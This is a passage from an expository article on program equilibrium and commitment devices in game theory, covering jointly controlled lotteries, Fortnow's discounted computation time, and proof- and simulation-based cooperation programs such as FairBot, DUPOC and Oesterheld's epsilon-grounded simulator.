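| **Row fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Row relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Fighting strictly dominates relinquishing, and each player's minimax payoff is 2. Both would do better if a fair coin decided who fights and who relinquishes, since each would then have an expected payoff of 5. They could take turns in a repeated game, but in a single play they need a coin that both trust, and the loser of the toss needs a reason to relinquish.

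In Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, an outside mechanism draws a combination of moves at random and privately recommends one to each player, who is free to ignore it. A player advised to relinquish would fight instead, so each player gets a payoff of 2 in any correlated equilibrium of this game.

Kalai and colleagues replace the outside coin with a jointly controlled lottery, an idea they take from earlier work by Manuel Blum and by Aumann and Michael Maschler. Each player's device has three parts:

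1. an agreement, which is a coded correlated strategy, or a symbol meaning "no commitment";
2. a number between 0 and 1;
3. a fall-back move.

If both devices contain the same agreement, the response function adds the two numbers and keeps only the fractional part of the sum. The agreement specifies the moves for each possible result. If the agreements differ, or if either player declines to commit, each device plays its own fall-back move.

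For a fair coin flip, the agreement can make Row fight and Column relinquish when the fractional part of the sum of their numbers is below 0.5, and the reverse otherwise. If Row picks 0.62 and Column picks 0.71, the sum is 1.33 and the fractional part is 0.33, so Row fights.

In equilibrium each player draws a number uniformly, with every part of the interval equally likely in proportion to its length. Suppose Row tries to improve the odds by always picking 0.3:

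| Column's number | Fractional part of the sum | Who fights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.5 | Row |
| 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.5 to 1 | Column |
| 0.7 to 1 | 0 to 0.3 | Row |

Row still fights with probability 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. If Row picks 0.9, Row fights when Column's number is between 0.1 and 0.6, which again has probability 0.5. Row's number only shifts Column's uniform draw around a circle. The lottery would fail if Row learned Column's number in advance. If Row knew it was 0.55, for example, Row could pick 0.6 and get a result of 0.15.

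If Row puts a different agreement in the device or does not commit at all, Column's device plays its fall-back move, which is to fight, and Row gets at most 2. Row also cannot back out after losing, because the devices carry out the moves.

Other agreements divide the interval differently. If Row fights whenever the result is below 0.8, Row's expected payoff is 8 and Column's is 2. The theorem states that any finite two-player game has a single voluntary device space whose equilibria include every feasible, individually rational payoff. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, an earlier version of the paper, notes that constructing this space requires knowing the players' possible moves but not their payoffs.

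An ordinary contract could contain the same kind of lottery. Kalai and colleagues imagine a custody dispute in which the child goes to one parent only if that parent insists and the other yields. The parent who insists then gets 3 and the one who yields gets 2. Any other combination gives both 0. Each parent submits the number 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope. Under the contract, the first parent insists and the second yields if the numbers match, and they switch roles if the numbers differ. A parent who picks 1 or 2 with equal probability expects 2.5 whatever the other does.

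Cryptography could replace the envelopes. Each parent publishes a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. In practice, nobody else can tell which until that parent reveals the factors.

### Why random devices achieve more than fixed programs

Punishment is harder in what Kalai and colleagues call a game with fighting options. There are two styles of fighting. When both players fight, the Copier does better if the styles match, and the Trend setter does better if they differ. The Trend setter's payoff comes first:

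| | Copier: style A | Copier: style B | Copier relinquishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trend setter: style A** | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 10, 0 |
| **Trend setter: style B** | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 10, 0 |
| **Trend setter relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Each player's minimax payoff is again 2, but a punisher can hold the other player to it only by choosing each style half the time, because the other player could get 3 against a predictable style. The devices cannot randomise, so each player must pick a fall-back style at random when choosing a device. The punishment would fail if the opponent's device could then read that style and pick the best reply. The response function prevents this because each device's fall-back move is fixed and cannot depend on the other's. Tennenholtz's model avoids this problem because the random draws come after the programs have finished.

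Those separate draws also limit the payoffs in Tennenholtz's equilibria. Suppose each player fights with probability p and uses the two styles equally often. Both fight with probability p² and then get 2 each on average. A given player fights alone with probability p(1 − p) and then gets 10. Each player's expected payoff is therefore 2p² + 10p(1 − p), or 10p − 8p², which is highest at p = 5/8, where it equals 3⅛. Even then, both players fight 39% of the time and both relinquish 14% of the time. A jointly controlled lottery eliminates both outcomes and gives each player 5 on average.

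Kalai and colleagues give 3⅛ each as the largest symmetric payoff that Tennenholtz's theorem allows in this game. Both players can do slightly better by mixing with different probabilities. If the Trend setter plays style A with probability 0.6, the Copier plays style B with probability 0.68, and both otherwise relinquish, their expected payoffs are about 3.14 and 3.13.

Tennenholtz's programs achieve less than the commitment devices, even though only the programs can output probabilities, because Tennenholtz considers only equilibria in which each player submits one definite program. The texts the programs read therefore contain no random element, and the moves are later drawn independently. In the commitment game, players choose their devices at random, so the random numbers are already in the devices when the response function determines the moves, and both moves can depend on the sum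 of those numbers. Players in a program game could get the same effect by writing random numbers into their programs, and Lance Fortnow later used this lottery in such a game.

An earlier folk theorem for players who act through agents, by Chaim Fershtman, Kenneth Judd and Ehud Kalai (1991), covers even less. It applies only to non-random combinations of moves that improve on a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises. The game with fighting options has no such equilibrium, so the theorem does not apply to it.

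### Limits and extensions

Kalai and colleagues set out to establish what is mathematically possible. They describe their commitment devices as mathematical constructs that may not be natural in real life, and they leave it to psychology and other fields to determine which devices are natural.

The theorem also uses infinitely many devices. A finite set is enough if the players accept probabilities in multiples of 1/n, and a fair coin flip needs only n = 2. With rational payoffs, however, a finite set can exactly produce every feasible, individually rational payoff only if those payoffs form a rectangle with horizontal and vertical sides.

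In the fight-or-relinquish game, these payoff pairs form a triangle. On the side from (2, 8) to (8, 2), the two players' payoffs add up to 10. In an equilibrium on that side, the players can use only devices whose payoffs against each other add up to 10. Among those devices, one player's gain is the other's loss, and a finite game of that kind has only one equilibrium payoff pair. A finite set of devices contains only finitely many such games, so it cannot produce all the points on the side.

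The same technique works with three or more players, but the punishers may have to correlate their moves too, which lowers the payoff to which they can hold a deviator. In the earlier example with two coins, players 1 and 2 can use a shared coin flip to show either two heads or two tails, which holds player 3 to ½ instead of ¾. The earlier version of the paper leaves open the question of whether groups should be able to use devices that only their own members can see.

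The main theorem assumes that neither player has private information, but Kalai and colleagues give an example in which devices also communicate such information. A treasure lies in one of three places with equal probability, and digging it up takes two people. Player 1 lives at the first place and player 2 at the second, and each knows only whether the treasure is at home. Without communication, they can find it at most two thirds of the time. Now give each player a choice of two devices. A stubborn device keeps its player at home. A flexible device sends its player to the other player's home if the other device is stubborn, and to the third place if both devices are flexible. If each player chooses the stubborn device when the treasure is at home and the flexible one otherwise, they always meet at the treasure.

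For games with private information in general, Forges (2013) proved in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* that the equilibrium payoffs are the feasible, individually rational ones that are also incentive compatible, meaning that no player would gain by acting on false private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) removed the incentive compatibility requirement in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* by adding devices that can verifiably reveal a player's information only if the other players' devices meet specified conditions.

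### Partly visible programs

Kalai and colleagues also left open what devices can achieve if the opponent can observe them only in part. Duclaux and colleagues studied this question for programs. In their model, a program receives a belief about the opponent's program instead of its text. The belief is a list of probabilities for the programs the opponent might have submitted, and a fixed rule determines it from the one actually submitted. The result is the ordinary program game if the belief always identifies the opponent's program with certainty, while choosing a program amounts to choosing a move in the base game if the belief is the same for every program.

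Partial information does not help if players can deviate without detection. Suppose that, for any program a player submits, any belief it receives and any move, the player could instead have submitted a program that looks the same to the opponent and makes that move. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the program equilibria in which nobody randomises then have exactly the same outcomes as the base game's Nash equilibria in which nobody randomises. For example, if programs could detect only the language of the opponent's program, Row could replace a cooperative program with a defecting one in the same language, and Column's program would still cooperate. The neutral devices in a voluntary device space are indistinguishable in the same way, which is why the flexible lawyer cannot reward cooperation in person.

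Duclaux and colleagues then measured how much information cooperation requires in the prisoner's dilemma, using the eight programs from their study of equilibrium selection. They adapted each program to act on a belief about its opponent. The adapted program works out what the original would do against each possible opponent, and cooperates if the probability that the original would cooperate is at least α, which they call the level of caution. An adapted DupocBot can be exploited, unlike the original, because its actual opponent may be a program with which the original would not have cooperated.

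The beliefs gave more weight to programs similar to the one the opponent had submitted. One version measured similarity by behaviour, counting the opponents against which two programs act differently. The other compared the structure of their source code. Transparency, t, is the share of the initial uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes on average. It ranges from 0 to 1, and Duclaux and colleagues varied it in steps of 0.01. They found these minimum levels for an equilibrium with full cooperation:

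| Caution α | Minimum t, similarity by behaviour | Minimum t, similarity by source code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

More cautious programs need more information, and programs that require certainty need complete information. Simulated populations changed abruptly at the same thresholds. With behavioural similarity and α = 0.8, every population ended in mutual defection at t = 0.47 and in full cooperation at t = 0.48. Mutual defection was still an equilibrium above the threshold, but no simulated population ended there. Below the thresholds, populations generally ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of t with behavioural similarity, where they kept cycling and mutual cooperation averaged about 20%.

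The exact thresholds apply only to these eight programs, and they depend on an unsolved problem about proof length, which affects how DupocBot plays against two of the others. Duclaux and colleagues assumed that DupocBot cannot find the proofs it needs within its limit, and so defects against both. When they assumed that it can find them, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold. At the higher levels of caution, cooperative equilibria also appeared in some ranges of low transparency, separated by gaps from the high-transparency region. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more information enlarges the set of equilibrium outcomes in general, since it can expose deviations but can also change how the programs behave.

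## Fortnow's discounted computation time and later programs that simulate or prove

Tennenholtz left loops out of the programming language so that every program would stop. In *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (2008), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow allowed any Turing machine but multiplied a player's payoff by a constant δ, slightly less than 1, for every step the player's program runs. Fortnow had proposed the idea that August in *Discounted Time* (2008), a post about measuring computation time on the blog Computational Complexity. The paper is dated December 2008, and the conference version (2009) followed at Stanford in July. The paper drew on a 2007 manuscript of the commitment folk theorem, which Kalai and colleagues published in 2010.

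### The price of a step

A program that stops after t steps earns its player δᵗ times the payoff in the base game. Economists discount future money with the same formula. Fortnow suggests a δ of about 1 − 10⁻¹². With that δ, a player whose program runs for a billion steps keeps 99.9% of the payoff, and one whose program runs for a trillion steps keeps about 37%.

With loops allowed, some programs never stop, so the rules have to cover them too. An output that is not a valid move counts as no move:

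| | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Both programs output a move** | own payoff, discounted | own payoff, discounted |
| **Only player 1's program does** | the best payoff that move could earn, discounted | 0 |
| **Only player 2's program does** | 0 | the best payoff that move could earn, discounted |
| **Neither does** | 0 | 0 |

Each player's payoff is discounted only for the steps their own program takes, because Fortnow did not want one player to suffer for the other's slow program. The programs are deterministic, but players can choose their programs at random.

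### The equilibrium programs

Each player draws a random string of n zeros and ones and writes it into an agreed program. The program then works as follows:

1. Check whether the opponent's program is the agreed one, apart from its random string.
2. If it is, combine the two strings by writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. Look up the result in an agreed table of pairs of moves, and play this player's move from that pair.
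3. If it is not, simulate the opponent's program. Once it outputs a move, play whatever leaves the opponent with the lowest payoff.

In the fight-or-relinquish game, suppose the players agree that Row will fight alone three times out of four and Column will fight alone otherwise. Strings of two digits are enough, with the results 00, 01 and 10 making Row fight and 11 making Column fight. For example, if Row's string is 01 and Column's is 11, the result is 10 and Row fights. As in the jointly controlled lottery, neither player can change the probabilities alone. Before discounting, Row's expected payoff is 7.5 and Column's is 2.5.

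If Column submits some other program, Row's program simulates it and then fights, regardless of the move it sees. Column gets 2 for fighting and 0 for relinquishing, both less than 2.5. Column could also try to keep the simulation from finishing by submitting a program that never stops, or one that simulates Row's program in return and so starts the regress that Howard wanted to avoid. Neither player's program would then produce a move, and Column would get 0. A long delay before moving only reduces Column's payoff, so Column has no reason to stall, even though stalling may also hurt Row.

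### What the theorem requires

Fortnow's folk theorem applies to any correlated strategy that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the other can force on them. For any positive margin, there is a discount factor δ close enough to 1 that the program game has an equilibrium in which each player's payoff is within that margin of their payoff from the correlated strategy.

The equilibrium is exact, but its payoffs are approximate for two reasons. The programs take time to compare their texts, which slightly reduces the payoffs. There are also more probability distributions than programs, so some distributions can only be approximated. For example, strings of n binary digits can only produce probabilities in multiples of 1/2ⁿ.

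The base game must have no negative payoffs. Fortnow and Santhanam (2009) point out in *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* that discounting gives players a reason to hurry towards a gain and put off a loss. Subtracting 4 from every payoff in Howard's table would change nothing in ordinary game theory, but under Fortnow's rules mutual cooperation would then give each player −2, while a player whose program never stops would get 0, so both players would stall.

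Finally, each player must be able to get more than the punishment payoff somewhere in the game. Fortnow calls this a non-empty interior and shows why it matters with this game:

| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays U** | 1, 5 | 1, 4 |
| **Row plays D** | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Row can always get 1 by playing U and can never get more. Suppose the players want the payoffs 1 and 3, for example by tossing a coin between (U, L) and (D, R). To do this, Row's program has to read Column's text, which takes time and leaves Row with slightly less than 1. Row does better with a program that plays U at once. So in any equilibrium near these payoffs, Row's program would have to move immediately, without reading Column's. It must also play U at least some of the time, or Column could not get 3. But then Column does better by always playing L, which earns 5 instead of 4 against U and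 the same as R against D. Row's best reply to L is U, and the payoffs become 1 and 5. In games that meet Fortnow's condition, a player would lose more from being punished than it could gain by saving a few steps.

### How low the punishment can go

Fortnow states the theorem for payoffs down to the "pure minimax", the minimax payoff when the punisher cannot randomise. The printed formula, which also swaps the two players' payoff functions, finds the deviator's highest payoff against each of the punisher's moves and takes the lowest of these. That threshold would be right if the punisher had to move first, but Fortnow's punishing program waits for the simulated move and then replies to it. Each of the deviator's moves therefore earns it the lowest payoff that any reply allows, and the best it can do is pick the move for which this payoff is highest. The correct threshold is this maximum of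 the minima, which is never higher than the printed one and can be much lower.

Take matching pennies with 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. A punisher who fixed a coin first would lose, and the deviator would get 1. A punisher who tossed a fair coin out of sight would hold the deviator to ½. Fortnow's program sees the deviator's coin before it chooses, so the deviator gets 0. Choosing a program at random doesn't help, because the simulation reveals what the chosen program does. The thresholds in three of the games used so far are:

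| Game | Fortnow's punishment | Minimax payoff with randomising | Printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (Howard's payoffs) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Game with fighting options | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Matching pennies, payoffs 1 and 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 |

Both earlier models guarantee a player the payoff in the middle column, Tennenholtz's through late random draws and Kalai and colleagues' through neutral devices, but Fortnow's model has neither.

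Equilibria can therefore be more unequal. The payoffs in matching pennies always add up to 1, so both earlier models allow only ½ each. Fortnow's programs can sustain a split of 0.99 and 0.01, since the player with 0.01 would get 0 by deviating. In the game with fighting options, the most unequal division of the 10 points is nearly 9 and 1, compared with 8 and 2 before. The proof supports a stronger theorem than the printed formula, which would exclude matching pennies altogether because no player can get more than 1. The lower bound on payoffs cannot drop any further, because a player can always submit a short program that immediately plays the move with the best worst case.

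### The largest integer, and chess

Discounting also produces equilibria in some games that otherwise have none. In the largest-integer game, two players each name a whole number. The player with the larger number wins 100, and a tie gives each player 50. However one player chooses a number, even at random, the other can name one big enough to win almost every time. They cannot both win almost every time, so the game has no Nash equilibrium.

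In the program game, both players can submit the same program, which outputs 1 if the opponent's program has the same text as its own, and otherwise simulates the opponent and outputs the opponent's number plus 1. Each player then gets just under 50, and a player who deviates gets 0. Fortnow and Santhanam analysed the same game with discounting but without access to the other player's code. That version still has an equilibrium, but both players spend so long producing enormous numbers that their payoffs shrink to zero.

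Fortnow's chess example assumes that a win is worth 100, a draw 50 and a loss 1, and that no fast method of perfect play exists. Perfect play is the equilibrium in the earlier models, but with a discount factor δ of 1 − 10⁻¹², even a certain win is worth less than resigning immediately if it takes more than about 4.6 trillion steps to compute. Fortnow conjectures that an equilibrium would look more like real chess, with a limited search and a rough evaluation of the positions it reaches, but doubts that anyone could describe it exactly.

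### Programs that look for a proof

The texts of Fortnow's programs must still match apart from the random strings, so Howard's extra spaces would make them fail too. Critch (2016) calls equality of programs a fragile condition.

A program can instead examine what its opponent will do. FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues describe, cooperates if Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves that the opponent will cooperate with it. No general method can determine whether a statement has a proof when the proof's length has no limit. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, therefore study a version that checks every text of up to k characters and defects if none is a valid proof that the opponent will cooperate. They call this version DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and it is the DupocBot in the simulations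 described earlier.

DUPOC always stops because it has only finitely many texts to check. If the axioms prove only true statements, it is also unexploitable, since it cooperates only with an opponent that cooperates.

Its behaviour against its own copy is harder to predict. Each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, which seems to require a proof about a proof about a proof, without end. Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 computer science students and faculty, and about 95% expected the search to fail. In fact, both copies cooperate if k is large enough. The reason is a theorem by the logician Martin Löb: if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S itself. Here S is the statement that both copies cooperate, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

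1. Construct a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "if Ψ is provable, both copies cooperate". Such self-reference is possible for the same reason that a program can contain its own description.
2. Suppose Ψ is provable. Then the system can also prove that Ψ is provable. Together, these prove that both copies cooperate.
3. Both copies find that proof and cooperate. So if Ψ is provable, both copies cooperate, which is just what Ψ asserts.
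4. Steps 2 and 3 therefore prove Ψ. By step 2, a proof of cooperation exists, and the copies find it.

The same argument works for two versions of DUPOC with different spacing or in different programming languages. But the outcome depends on what the programs try to prove. CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, but for large k, two copies of CUPOD find such proofs and both defect. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates, and Duclaux and colleagues later settled the question with a computer-checked proof.

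FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn more. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that the opponent defects against a constant defector. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot.

If a program searches for a proof by checking texts in alphabetical order, the time it needs grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues answer that a program could try the proof of mutual cooperation first and finish in a fraction of a second. That helps only if the opponent's code is easy to reason about. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

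### Programs that simulate with a chance of stopping

A program can simulate its opponent without such understanding, but two programs that simulate each other never stop. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) gives a simple remedy. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without running the opponent's program. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent's program would play against it and copies that move.

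When two such programs meet, each simulation has a chance ε of ending the chain. The chain runs for more than n simulations with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ⁺¹, which approaches zero as n grows, so both programs stop with probability 1. On average, a program leads to (1 − ε)/ε simulations, or 19 if ε is 0.05. The last simulation cooperates and every earlier one copies it, so both programs always cooperate.

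Oesterheld's program does not fully meet Barasz and colleagues' standard of being unexploitable, but an opponent gains little by exploiting it. With Howard's payoffs and ε = 0.05, a constant defector gets 1.1 on average and the program gets 0.95. The defector would have got 2 by cooperating. More generally, an opponent that cooperates with probability q gets 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q on average, so it does best by always cooperating as long as ε is below one half. A smaller ε reduces what a defector can gain but makes the chain of simulations longer.

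An opponent that never stops remains a problem, because a simulation of it never stops either. Oesterheld excludes such programs or assigns them a default move such as defection.

Oesterheld compares the program to TIT-FOR-TAT. The chance of immediate cooperation corresponds to the first round, and the simulated move corresponds to the opponent's last move. Other repeated-game strategies that respond only to the opponent's last move can become programs in the same way.

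Like FairBot, the program cooperates with a constant cooperator. Filan (2026), in the interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, considers this a defect, but Oesterheld is less sure. A player might choose at random between a constant cooperator and a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with constant cooperators. An opponent that exploited the constant cooperator would then lose the other program's cooperation.

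### Simulation with three or more players

The method breaks down if a program has to simulate two opponents. Each simulation can then start two more, and when ε is small, new simulations tend to start faster than old ones finish. If ε is 0.05, Cooper and colleagues' calculation implies that the programs stop at most about 5% of the time.

Their solution gives all the programs the same list of random numbers. A program's depth is the number of entries before the first one below ε. Each program simulates every program on the same list with entries removed from the front, so every simulation has a smaller depth. At depth zero, a program moves without running any simulations. These programs can reach every feasible payoff, including those that need correlated moves, as long as each player gets strictly more than the minimax payoff.

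Without a shared list of random numbers, programs that simulate each other cannot reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows. Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects while the others cooperate, the defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does, but a single lawyer cannot stop a defector. In Tennenholtz's model, full cooperation is an equilibrium because if one pirate changes his program's text, the other two programs can both respond by hiring a lawyer.

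Now suppose that the programs only simulate one another, each with its own random numbers, and that pirate 1 defects three quarters of the time. Pirate 1's program can tie the defection to a random number that stays the same throughout any one pirate's simulations. Each of the other two then detects it with probability at most ¾, independently of the other, so they both hire a lawyer at most 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 averages 10.75. If they respond by defecting instead, pirate 1 still averages about 10.66, because the lowest-numbered defectors take their gold first.

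More elaborate simulations do not help, because a program can detect a deviation only from a greater depth than the one where it occurs. Suppose pirate 1 reaches some depth at least three quarters of the time and defects from there on. To deter this, pirate 2 must reach the next depth at least three quarters of the time. But pirate 2 could defect from that depth on, so pirate 1 must reach the one after it just as often, and so on without end. No program that halts can reach every depth that often. The result applies to programs that use the others' code only by running it and that do not punish by refusing to halt.

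The prisoner's dilemma avoids this problem because each move in Howard's table adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, whatever the other player does. In games with this property, Cooper and colleagues' programs can reach, without a shared list, any payoffs that players can produce by randomising independently, provided each player gets more than their minimax payoff.

### Whether the different programs cooperate

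Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that in the prisoner's dilemma, players who give up exact matching can cooperate even if they choose different designs. It covers DUPOC, PrudentBot, Oesterheld's own program and CIMCIC, a program by Critch and colleagues that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. With one change to PrudentBot, any two of the four cooperate and form a program equilibrium. The self-recognising program defects against all of them.

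CIMCIC against Oesterheld's program is the easiest case. Oesterheld's program either cooperates outright or copies CIMCIC, so it must cooperate if CIMCIC does, and CIMCIC can prove this directly from the code. PrudentBot needs the change because Oesterheld's program sometimes cooperates with a constant defector. The original PrudentBot cooperates only if its opponent is certain to defect against a constant defector, so it would not cooperate with Oesterheld's program. The revised version requires only a sufficiently high probability of defection.

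People designed these programs to respond to their opponents. In *Parametric Open Source Games*, Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026) studied whether players could instead learn to do so through small adjustments. Each player chooses a number, and the probability of cooperating rises with the player's own number and, to a degree γ, with the opponent's. Both players keep adjusting their numbers to raise their payoffs. From a neutral start, they move towards cooperation only if γ exceeds a threshold, which is one half for Howard's payoffs. When the players also had to learn how strongly to respond to each other, they reached cooperation if they started above the threshold, but did not reliably do so if they started with no response.
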